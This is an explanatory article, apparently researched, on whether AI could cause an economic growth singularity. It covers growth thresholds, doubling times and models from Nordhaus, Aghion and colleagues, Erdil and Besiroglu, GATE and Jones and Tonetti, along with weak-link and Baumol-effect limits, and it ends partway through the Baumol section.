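# Is an AI-driven growth singularity near, and which economic indicators would show it?

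## What is a growth singularity, and how does it differ from a boom?

A growth singularity is a lasting jump in economic growth to tens of percent a year, compared with the roughly 2% that rich countries have long managed. In the usual account, machines take over human work and then help to produce more machines and ideas, so each round of growth speeds up the next. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus showed how to look for this process in ordinary statistics. He dated the singularity to the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

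In a boom, growth runs above its usual rate for a few years, because idle workers and factories go back to work or firms spend heavily on building, and then it falls back. Suppose spending on data centers climbs from 2% of an economy to 4% over two years and no other spending falls. The climb adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years. Once the spending settles at 4%, it adds nothing more to growth, apart from whatever the data centers themselves make possible.

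Growth can be even faster during a recovery. If output falls from 100 to 80 and then returns to 100, growth in the second year is 25%. That exceeds Nordhaus's threshold, even though the economy is no richer than it was before the slump.

### The economic terms

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. Real GDP leaves out the effect of rising prices. If GDP in dollars rises 6% while prices rise 3%, real GDP grows about 3%. If the population also grows 1%, real GDP per person grows about 2%. In the United States, trend growth in real GDP per person has been very steady. Moneywise, describing a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, put it at 1.9% a year over more than 150 years.

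Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A workshop that produces $8,000 of goods in 100 hours has a labor productivity of $80 an hour. Labor productivity can rise without a boom. If machines take over half of an economy's working hours and GDP stays the same, labor productivity doubles.

Capital means the machines, buildings, software and other assets that people use to produce things. Information capital is the part made up of computers, communications equipment, software and similar assets. A country with $300 of capital and $100 of yearly output has a capital-output ratio of 3. If $60 of that output goes to workers and $40 to the owners of capital, the labor share is 60% and the capital share is the remaining 40%.

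Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that neither more labor nor more capital explains. If hours worked in the same country rise 1%, capital 3% and output 3%, the extra hours account for 0.6 percentage points of growth (60% of 1%) and the extra capital for 1.2 (40% of 3%). The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. Economists tend to attribute it to better technology and organization, but because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes errors in the other figures.

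The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. If machine time becomes 10% cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using 5% more of it per hour of labor, the elasticity is about 0.5, and machines' share of spending falls. If firms use 20% more, the elasticity is about 2, and the share grows. The share grows only when the elasticity is above one, and for Nordhaus the key question about a singularity is whether information capital meets that condition.

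The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a loan charges 5% and lenders expect prices to rise 3%, the real rate is about 2%. The yield on inflation-indexed government bonds is a direct measure of the real rate.

### Four kinds of faster growth

A claim that AI will "raise growth" can mean different things. The mildest is a one-time rise in the level of output. Suppose AI makes every worker 10% more productive over five years and then stops adding to productivity. Growth runs at about 4% instead of 2% during those years, then returns to 2%. The country stays 10% richer than it would otherwise have been. The modest AI scenario in the Dallas chart is of this sort. Moneywise reported that it adds 0.3 percentage points to growth over a decade and leaves Americans with roughly $2,900 more each per year by 2050.

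A permanently higher growth rate, one that steps up once and then holds, is a much larger claim, because the gap between the new path and the old one widens every year. Such a step has happened before. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) points out that average growth per person in industrial countries has been roughly constant for two centuries. Before that, it was far lower. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Korinek described the Industrial Revolution as a rise in the world's growth rate from near zero to something over 2% a year.

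Growth could also keep accelerating. An economy might grow 2% this year, 3% next year, 4% the year after, and so on without limit. Its growth rate would reach 20% after 18 years, but its output on any given date would still be finite. Trammell and Korinek call this a "Type I growth explosion", and the explosive case in Nordhaus's model behaves this way.

Their "Type II" explosion is the strangest of the possibilities: output becomes infinite in finite time. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write the underlying equation as

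dY/dt ∝ Y^c, with c > 1,

where Y is output and the left-hand side is its rate of increase. Take c = 2. The growth rate is then proportional to output, so it doubles whenever output doubles. An economy that starts out growing at 5% a year needs ten years for its first doubling, five for the second, two and a half for the third. The doublings pile up, and all of them, infinitely many, fit inside 20 years.

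No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must stop describing the real world at some point before year 20. The singularity is a mathematical idealization of very fast growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the example above, the later doublings would have to take weeks, then hours, then seconds, which is impossible if a factory needs at least three months to build another factory. Growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity, and Ord thinks recent work has neglected such cases.

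These paths can look alike in the data at first. Three years of 4% growth would fit an ordinary boom, a one-time gain, a permanent step up or the start of an explosion.

### Doubling times and thresholds

Growth rates are easy to misjudge because they compound. The table shows how long an economy takes to double at various constant growth rates, and how large it is after 15 and 30 years as a multiple of its starting size.

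| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 15% | 5 | 8 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |

If a country produces $90,000 per person, 15 years of growth would raise that to about $121,000 at 2% a year, $1.4 million at 20%, and $4.6 million at 30%.

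In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate that implies. Doubling incomes in that time sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would raise incomes tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. They add that growth will not jump overnight, so faster growth later has to make up for a slow start. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling incomes by year 15 takes about 6% a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes about 25%.

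Three thresholds are in common use, and they measure different things. Nordhaus uses a 20% growth rate for an economy, which he applied to American data. The literature on explosive growth uses 30% annual growth in world output, about ten times the modern rate. A 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson uses that figure, as do Erdil and Besiroglu, who define it exactly by requiring world output in some year to exceed 130% of its highest value in all earlier years. Measuring from the previous peak excludes a quick recovery from a crash. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier private wager, covering the years to 2043, that uses the same 130% threshold.

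*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), another wager, sets the lowest threshold of the three. The side betting on fast growth wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033.

The gap between 15% growth in one country and 30% growth worldwide is larger than it looks. If a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the United States' share, grew 30% in a year while everyone else grew 3%, world output would rise by only about 10%. How long the growth lasts also matters. A single year at 15% would settle the bet, but it could come from a rapid one-time gain, after which growth might drop back to 2%.

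### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a sensible value, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used the word in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend. He recalled their conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Ulam did not mention thinking machines or economics in this remark.

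The idea of machines designing better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine as intelligent as a gifted person, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, meaning far faster progress than ever before, and guessed that it would come in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he gave the argument its lasting form. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity will also design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion".

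Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Neither Good nor Vinge put a figure on economic growth in these texts.

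In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, predicted that within his own time "computers will be able to do anything a man can do". But he expected them to bring a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus quotes both predictions. Robert Gray (1970), who reviewed the book for a student newspaper, called the combination a "remarkable juxtaposition".

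Simon foresaw machines able to do all human work, but he expected the economy to grow at about the pace of the 1960s. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in a review that *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes, extended Simon's forecast at 3% a year to an average family income of $112,000 by 2045, and doubted that people would keep wanting more for that long. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966 that he expected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. He saw no difficulty in spending them, and wrote that the world's economic problems were problems of scarcity. Doubling in 20 years means growth of 3.5% a year, which was close to the pace of the time. An essay on automation in The New York Review of Books from the same decade put the growth of American output per hour at 3% a year since the war, up from 2% between 1909 and 1947.

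Nordhaus thinks this combination is unlikely. He argues that if computers can do anything people can do, productivity would probably accelerate greatly, and that Simon missed this because his analysis did not work when capital's share of income keeps rising.

### An intelligence explosion and a growth explosion

In the simplest models, Good's explosion in what machines can do leads to a growth singularity, which is an explosion in how much the economy produces. The economist Basil Halperin writes output as A^γ × L^α, where A is the level of technology, L is labor, and the exponents measure how strongly output responds to each. As long as γ is above zero, any explosion in A causes the same kind of explosion in output. With γ at one half, for example, a hundredfold improvement in A raises output tenfold, and this can repeat without limit.

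The formula assumes that better technology always helps, whatever else is in short supply. Suppose instead that every product takes one hour of thinking and one hour of physical work, and neither can replace the other. If AI makes the thinking free and instant, the people who did it move to physical work, and output doubles. After that, output will not rise again however much AI improves, because every product still takes an hour of physical work. Spread over 15 years, the doubling would add a little under five percentage points to annual growth, which is enormous by modern standards but far below 20%. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be held back by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

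The history of computing partly supports this. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet American economic growth stayed ordinary throughout. He explains that "the economy does not run on bits alone", because production also needs labor, energy and materials, and people need physical goods such as food. This evidence is limited, though, because those computers mostly helped people work and seldom replaced them outright. In Nordhaus's example, going from two pilots in an aircraft to one doubles labor productivity, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

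Someone can therefore expect an explosion in AI capabilities and still doubt that economic growth will explode. Moll and Imas believe that a capabilities explosion is already under way, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, likewise predicts an intelligence explosion, followed by a temporary spurt in growth and then a somewhat higher steady rate. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues take explosive growth very seriously, but in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* they argue that the wider economy would get this boost only if abundant machine intelligence were put to work throughout it.

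A growth singularity may also be possible without machines cleverer than people. In a later revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, since machines could then build more machines, whereas automating research alone might not. On that view, machines that could do all the work people do, and were cheap enough to copy in large numbers, would be enough.

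## How could AI make growth accelerate?

Saving and investing can give an economy more machines but not more workers, so economists call capital accumulable and labor non-accumulable. If a farm with ten workers keeps buying tractors, the eleventh tractor adds little because nobody is free to drive it. For the same reason, investment alone cannot keep output per person rising for long.

AI could accelerate growth in two ways. If machines can do workers' jobs, firms can add labor by buying machines, which then help produce more machines. If machines can also do research, new ideas no longer depend on the number of scientists. Economists have modeled these effects separately and together, and they disagree about how much human work machines must take over before growth explodes.

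### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus uses a standard growth model with two inputs. One is information capital. The other is labor, which in this model also stands for every other input. Output is

Y = F(A × K, L),

where K is the amount of information capital, A is the productivity of each unit of it, L is labor, and F is the rule that turns the inputs into output. Labor grows slowly, at rate n. A grows quickly, at a constant rate h, and this is the only technical progress. People save a constant fraction s of output, which becomes new capital, while a fraction δ of the old capital wears out each year.

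The capital stock therefore grows at the rate sY/K − δ. If people save 20% of output and the capital-output ratio is 2, investment adds 10% to the stock each year before wear. Each unit also becomes more productive, so effective capital (A × K) grows at h + sY/K − δ. The growth of output is a weighted average of that rate and the growth of labor:

growth of Y = α × (h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n.

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises 1%. In a competitive economy, it equals capital's share of income. Because effective capital grows much faster than labor, future growth depends on how α changes. The elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor determines that change.

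| Elasticity | Capital share in the long run | Output growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Falls toward zero | Falls to n, so output per person stops growing |
| Exactly one | Stays at α | Settles at n + αh/(1 − α) |
| Above one | Rises toward 100% | Tends to h + sY/K − δ, which keeps rising |

With an elasticity below one, economic growth eventually depends only on labor growth, and further progress in computing has no effect on the economy. With an elasticity of exactly one, α stays constant. If α is one third, h is 10% and the labor force is constant, output grows at a fast but steady 5% a year forever.

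With an elasticity above one, labor drops out of the formula and output becomes proportional to A × K. The eleventh tractor is then as useful as the first, because it needs no driver. If we ignore wear, growth tends to

h + sY/K.

This sum keeps rising because output per unit of capital, Y/K, grows at rate h. Suppose h is 10%, people save 20% of output, and output is half the size of the capital stock. Growth is then 10% + (20% × 0.5) = 20%. Y/K doubles about every seven years, so growth rises to 30% after seven years, 50% after 14, and 90% after 21.

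Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check that it wasn't a mistake and wouldn't take millennia to appear. He held labor constant, set h at 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. In the simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and it exceeds 200% a year after about 70 years. If effective capital grows more slowly, the acceleration takes much longer.

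Wages in the simulation also soar, growing 200% a year by year 80, because output grows much faster than labor's share of income falls toward zero. In the usual form of this production function, an elasticity of 1.25 means that wages rise 0.8% for each 1% rise in output per worker. When output per worker has risen 32-fold, wages have risen 16-fold and labor's share has halved.

That reassuring result depends on treating all workers as one group. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which information capital can replace unskilled workers perfectly but skilled workers only in part. The unskilled wage then falls along with the price of computing. He compares these workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who were highly paid for adding long columns of figures quickly until adding machines arrived. Computers could instead replace doctors and teachers while manual work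 survives.

The result depends mainly on the assumed elasticity. An elasticity above one means, among other things, that an economy could produce something with no labor at all, so labor can never become a bottleneck. The long-run outcome changes at exactly one: growth per person eventually dies out at 0.99 and eventually explodes at 1.01, though the explosion takes an extremely long time to arrive. The other important assumption is h, the rate at which information capital improves. Nordhaus takes this rate as given, so his model can produce explosive growth without machines that do research.

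He also asks whether consumers could cause a singularity by shifting their spending toward information products as these get cheaper. Growth would then rise toward the rate of productivity growth in the information sector, but no higher. Growth can rise without bound only if capital produces more capital, and a film or phone service that people consume does not help to build the next one.

### Automating task by task

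A single elasticity for the whole economy says little about how automation actually happens. The economist Joseph Zeira instead described production as a list of tasks. People do the tasks that nobody has automated, and capital does the rest. In the simplest version the elasticity between tasks is one, capital's share of income α equals the share of tasks that machines do, and long-run growth per person is

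g/(1 − α),

where g is the growth rate of technology. Dividing by 1 − α captures a multiplier: better technology raises output, people invest part of the gain, and the new capital raises output again. If technology improves 1% a year, growth per person is 1.5% when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half, and 10% when they do nine tenths.

Aghion and colleagues point out that this does not fit the past. Automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and the capital share should both have risen, but they were roughly constant over most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore focus on the case where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which means that plenty of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. In that case, partial automation does not make growth explode, because the tasks left to people limit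 output.

Once machines can do every task, however, output is A × K and growth is

g + sA − δ.

This is the same limit that Nordhaus finds, since A here equals Y/K. He assumes that labor is easy to replace from the start, whereas Aghion and colleagues reach the limit even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, provided that machines eventually do all of them.

One of their simulations matters for choosing indicators because it shows that growth can accelerate for a long time while capital's share stays flat, which cannot happen in Nordhaus's model. In the simulation, general technology improves at 2% a year, and tasks are automated at just the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. The growth rate rises faster and faster throughout that time. Capital's share stays constant because automation raises it as much as the growing abundance of capital lowers it.

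Machines that do every task could bring explosive growth even if nobody had another new idea. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that invests part of its output in ordinary capital and part in AI workers, each as productive as an average American worker. Doubling both inputs doubles output. They find that long-run growth exceeds 30% a year if building an AI worker costs no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000,

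where s is again the fraction of output that people save. From the price of AI chips and a best guess at how much computation the human brain performs, they put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

That calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If matching a worker took ten times as much computation, it would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu also treat depreciation as negligible next to 30% growth, yet their price of computation assumes that a chip runs for three years. Replacing a third of the digital workforce every year would use up much of the investment. But they also assume that chips never get cheaper or better, and hardware progress would make the condition easier to meet.

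### Automating research

Any number of people can use the same idea. A thousand factories, for example, can share one furnace design, though each needs its own furnace. Doubling an economy's workers and machines should therefore double output even with the old designs. Doubling research as well brings better designs, so output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns.

Growth has not exploded for this reason so far, and the usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find. Let A now stand for technology in general and S for research effort. In the model that Aghion and colleagues build on, the growth rate of A is proportional to

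S / A^(1 − φ).

The number φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below one, the same research effort yields a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances, so steady growth requires ever more research. The steady growth rate of technology equals the growth rate of research effort divided by 1 − φ. If φ is −1, for example, research effort must grow 2% a year to keep technology growing 1%. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. People create growth through research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can rise, and ultimately on population growth.

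Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this theory fits the record relatively well. It implies, for instance, that the fastest sustained economic growth should roughly match the fastest population growth, around 3% a year. They grant that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get.

AI could accelerate growth by doing some of the research. Suppose it takes over half of all research tasks, and no task can substitute for another. The same scientists can then concentrate on the other half, so effective research doubles. Technology advances faster for a while, but as ideas get harder to find, growth returns to its old rate. Growth stays higher only if automation continues. If AI takes over half of the remaining tasks every decade, effective research doubles every decade, even if the number of scientists never changes.

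When AI does every research task, capital takes the place of scientists, and the yearly increase in technology becomes

K × A^φ.

Better technology raises output, people invest part of that output in more research machines, and those machines improve technology further. Aghion and colleagues show that if φ is above zero, this feedback loop makes output infinite in finite time, a Type II explosion.

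A simpler equation, in which A replaces K, shows why zero is the dividing line. Technology then increases by A^(1 + φ) a year, so its growth rate is A^φ. That rate rises as technology advances if φ is positive, stays constant if φ is zero and falls if φ is negative. If φ is positive, the time to the singularity is 1/(φ × the initial growth rate). For technology that starts out growing 5% a year, that is 40 years if φ is 0.5 and 200 years if φ is 0.1.

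Aghion and colleagues also give a condition for an economy in which machines do only some of the work. Let α be the share of tasks that machines do in producing goods, β the share that they do in research, and σ the percentage by which output rises when technology improves 1%. Growth explodes if

γ = [σ/(1 − α)] × [β/(1 − φ)]

is greater than one. The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when technology improves 1%. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when capital rises 1%. Their product is therefore how much improvement comes back after one trip around the loop. If α, β and φ are all one half and σ is one, γ is 2, and growth explodes while people still do half the tasks.

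The formula also shows how automating production can make up for difficult research. Suppose φ is −1, so that ideas quickly get harder to find, while AI does all the research and σ is one. If machines do a third of the tasks in producing goods, γ is 0.75 and there is no explosion. If they do more than half, γ exceeds one and there is an explosion. This fits Trammell and Korinek's doubt that automating research would be enough on its own.

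The formula makes a growth explosion seem easy to reach because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between tasks, so abundant machine work can always make up for scarce human work. If the elasticity is below one, the tasks still left to people limit growth, and Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion again requires machines to do every task.

Erdil and Besiroglu give the condition for explosive growth in an economy where AI does all the work, in both production and research. Let b be the percentage by which output rises when capital, including AI workers, rises 1%. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises 1%. Growth explodes if r + b is greater than one. If copying every factory and worker would double output, b is one, and any positive r is enough. Using published estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find,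 they calculate that growth could still explode with b as low as 0.68.

Those estimates are based on human research, and AI might face different difficulties. Research gets harder partly because scientists have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. An AI that can take in far more of what people already know would have less of this problem. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, an AI will have no more of them to find than people do. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond, where the fish available don't depend on the skill of the fishermen.

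### Several loops at once

Better chips speed up research on software, better software helps engineers design chips, and both may help chemists and biologists. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy as a network of such fields, rather than treating research as a single activity. Progress and automation in one field make research in others more productive, and rising output pays for more research everywhere. In the model, growth explodes if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

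Feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate can do so in combination. Suppose a 10% improvement in software speeds up software research enough to produce a further 8% improvement. That leads to 6.4%, then about 5%, and the improvements shrink toward zero. If the 10% improvement also raises output, and the extra output funds enough research for another 3%, then each 10% improvement leads to a further 11% and the improvements get larger.

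Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research, along with just 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if task automation advances fast enough. The six-year figure assumes fully automated software research and strong links between fields, so it is not a forecast from today.

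Forethought, a research group, gives rough odds in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that each loop alone could sustain accelerating progress in AI: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are a matter of judgment, though the paper draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the economists behind the network model. The odds concern progress in AI, not economic growth.

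An explosion in AI's abilities could spread to the wider economy through research. In another example from Aghion and colleagues, an AI improves its own ability at mental tasks without limit and then invents ways to make physical work more productive, so output explodes too. Output could not explode this way if the laws of nature cap the productivity of physical work.

### GATE

The research organization Epoch AI has built a model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), that quantifies how investment leads to growth. The model, described in *GATE* (2025), combines accounts of how computing power produces more capable AI and how AI automates tasks with a growth model in which investment responds to returns. Investment pays for computation, which trains and runs AI systems. Those systems take over tasks and raise output, and part of that output pays for more computation. The economist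 Ben Golub, reviewing the model, noted that its "digital workers" make labor an input that can be accumulated.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of them. Their model produces these figures even though tasks in it are poor substitutes for one another, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

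If AI provides practically unlimited labor for 30% of tasks, the people who did them can move to the other 70%. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, the economy's effective supply of labor then rises to about 2.5 times its old level, compared with only about 1.7 times if people cannot change tasks. If the larger increase happens over five years, effective labor grows 20% a year, and output can keep pace if investment in other capital does. The gain happens once, so growth stays high only if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

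The acceleration therefore depends mostly on how fast automation happens. The same 2.5-fold gain spread over 50 years would add less than two percentage points a year. Automation is fast in GATE because investment in it is enormous. In the default simulation, the best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion commitment.

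They distrust the model's default figures and consider its forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To get more conservative estimates, they added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers cannot move between tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

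The first two obstacles lower the initial investment only to around 15% of world output, still far more than anyone was spending. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the gap. They think the world may be investing too little in AI, but accept that investors may see problems the model leaves out. Either way, the gap makes the model's dates less reliable, because automation comes later if investors spend much less than the model assumes.

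GATE also leaves out the slow spread of new technology through the economy and the robots needed for manual work, which makes its projected growth too fast. But it omits growth in total factor productivity too, so AI in the model does not raise output by inventing better ways to make things, and including that would speed growth up. Potlogea and Ho treat the results as qualitative and argue against near-certainty on either side.

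### Data-Driven Automation

Nordhaus's model requires machines that easily replace labor, and it takes their improvement as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) drops both assumptions. It starts from the fact that AI systems learn from data, much of which people produce by doing their jobs. When a law firm handles cases, for example, it builds up a record from which an AI can learn to do the same work.

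In this model, doing a task produces data about it. More data makes machines better at the task, though each addition helps less than the last. Firms use a machine whenever it is cheaper than a person, so machines gradually take over more tasks. This raises output, which creates more data.

If the amount of capital is fixed, this loop is weak. Machines may take over many tasks quickly at first, but the share left to people then falls more and more slowly, following a power law. In a simple case, that share would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. A long tail of jobs remains because capital is scarce and firms can use it more profitably elsewhere.

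When people can also invest in more capital, Farboodi and colleagues prove that output can become infinite in finite time, by which point machines do every task. They explain the intuition with an economy in which output Y equals A × K, where K is capital. If people save and invest a fraction s of output, it grows at a rate of about s × A, ignoring depreciation. Data makes A rise with output, so A is proportional to Y^ω, where ω is small but positive. The yearly increase in output is therefore proportional to Y^(1 + ω), and an exponent above one produces a Type II explosion.

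The proof gives no reason to expect the explosion soon. Suppose ω is 0.1 and output initially grows 4% a year. A tenfold rise in output then lifts growth only to about 5%, and the singularity is 250 years away.

The result holds even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. While people still do some tasks, labor and capital may also be poor substitutes in the economy as a whole. But within each task a machine can fully replace a worker, and machines take over one task after another as data and capital accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues thus replace Nordhaus's assumption with another strong one, that machines can do every task given enough data and capital. They also assume that data never loses its value, so the gains from learning keep building up even as capital wears out.

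With that assumption replaced, wages in the model stagnate in the long run while output explodes, because employers will not pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages soar as output explodes. Neither stagnant nor rising wages would therefore rule out an approaching singularity.

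## What could keep growth ordinary even if AI is very capable?

Most economists who doubt that growth will soon accelerate accept that it could explode once machines do nearly everything. They doubt it will accelerate before then, because the work people still do can limit growth across the whole economy, and energy, buildings, laws and customers may limit it too.

### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that machines cannot yet do and that limit total output however cheap the other tasks become. Suppose production needs two tasks, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the amounts of each that get done. If the elasticity of substitution between them is σ, output is

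Y = (Y₁^((σ − 1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With σ at 0.5, this becomes much simpler:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂.

If the amounts of both tasks start at 2, output is 1. Suppose AI then makes the first task cheap. Doing ten times as much of it raises output to 1.82, and doing a hundred times as much raises output to 1.98. Even an unlimited amount would raise output only to 2, because the amount of the second task hasn't changed. Making half of the economy's work free therefore doubles output, and further progress on that half adds nothing.

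Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free and nothing else changes, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. They also consider AI that does every task a remote worker could do at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. With 0.75 it more than triples, and with an elasticity of one it becomes infinite.

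People who did the free tasks can move to the others, an important gain that the formula leaves out. In the two-task example, this doubles the number of workers on the second task, so output reaches 4 instead of 2. The table shows the highest output an economy can reach, as a multiple of its old output, if people originally did all the tasks.

| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
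|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

These are ceilings, and growth also depends on how fast the economy approaches them. A 7.2-fold rise requires growth of 14% a year over 15 years, but only 2.7% a year over 75. Weak links therefore prevent partial automation from producing endless growth, but they still allow a decade or two of very fast growth.

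### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti use history to estimate how fast automation might go. In their model, either people or machines can do a given task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. No statistical agency publishes the share of tasks automated by each date, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. This "heroic measurement", as they call it, puts the automated share of tasks in American private business at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

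Jones and Tonetti calculate from these figures that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. A firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same, but it gains more as the machine keeps improving. If automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth since then.

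In the simulated future, the economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, in research as well as production, which leads to more ideas.

In the version that matches American private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In a second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. But growth in this version starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual American trend. If machines begin to improve that fast only in the 2030s, these dates would also be later.

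The slow version depends on uncertain numbers. If automation has gone half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the simulation, a 1% improvement in ideas leads, after one trip around the feedback loop, to a further 0.95% improvement. At that strength, growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though it would take a very long time to get there. A slightly stronger loop would make growth explode. The simulation is therefore better evidence that acceleration is slow than of where it ends.

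The evidence for a low elasticity is stronger. Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labor almost always get figures below one, and Jones and Tonetti cite results from 0.3 to 0.7. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing easily replaced other inputs, that share should have grown. But all of this evidence comes from machines that could do only a limited range of work.

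Critics mostly dispute how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, discusses a version of the model in which growth reached at most 13% by 2040. The post predicts much earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links.

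### The Baumol effect

When one part of an economy improves quickly and another slowly, spending often shifts toward the slow part. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. For example, televisions have become cheap while health care and child care have become expensive. Wages explain much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation compares a barista in Washington, who earned about $17 an hour plus tips in 2023, with the average Indian worker, who earned $2 to $3. Washington cafés have to pay more because they compete for workers with employers whose workers produce a lot, not because the barista is six times as good at pouring coffee.

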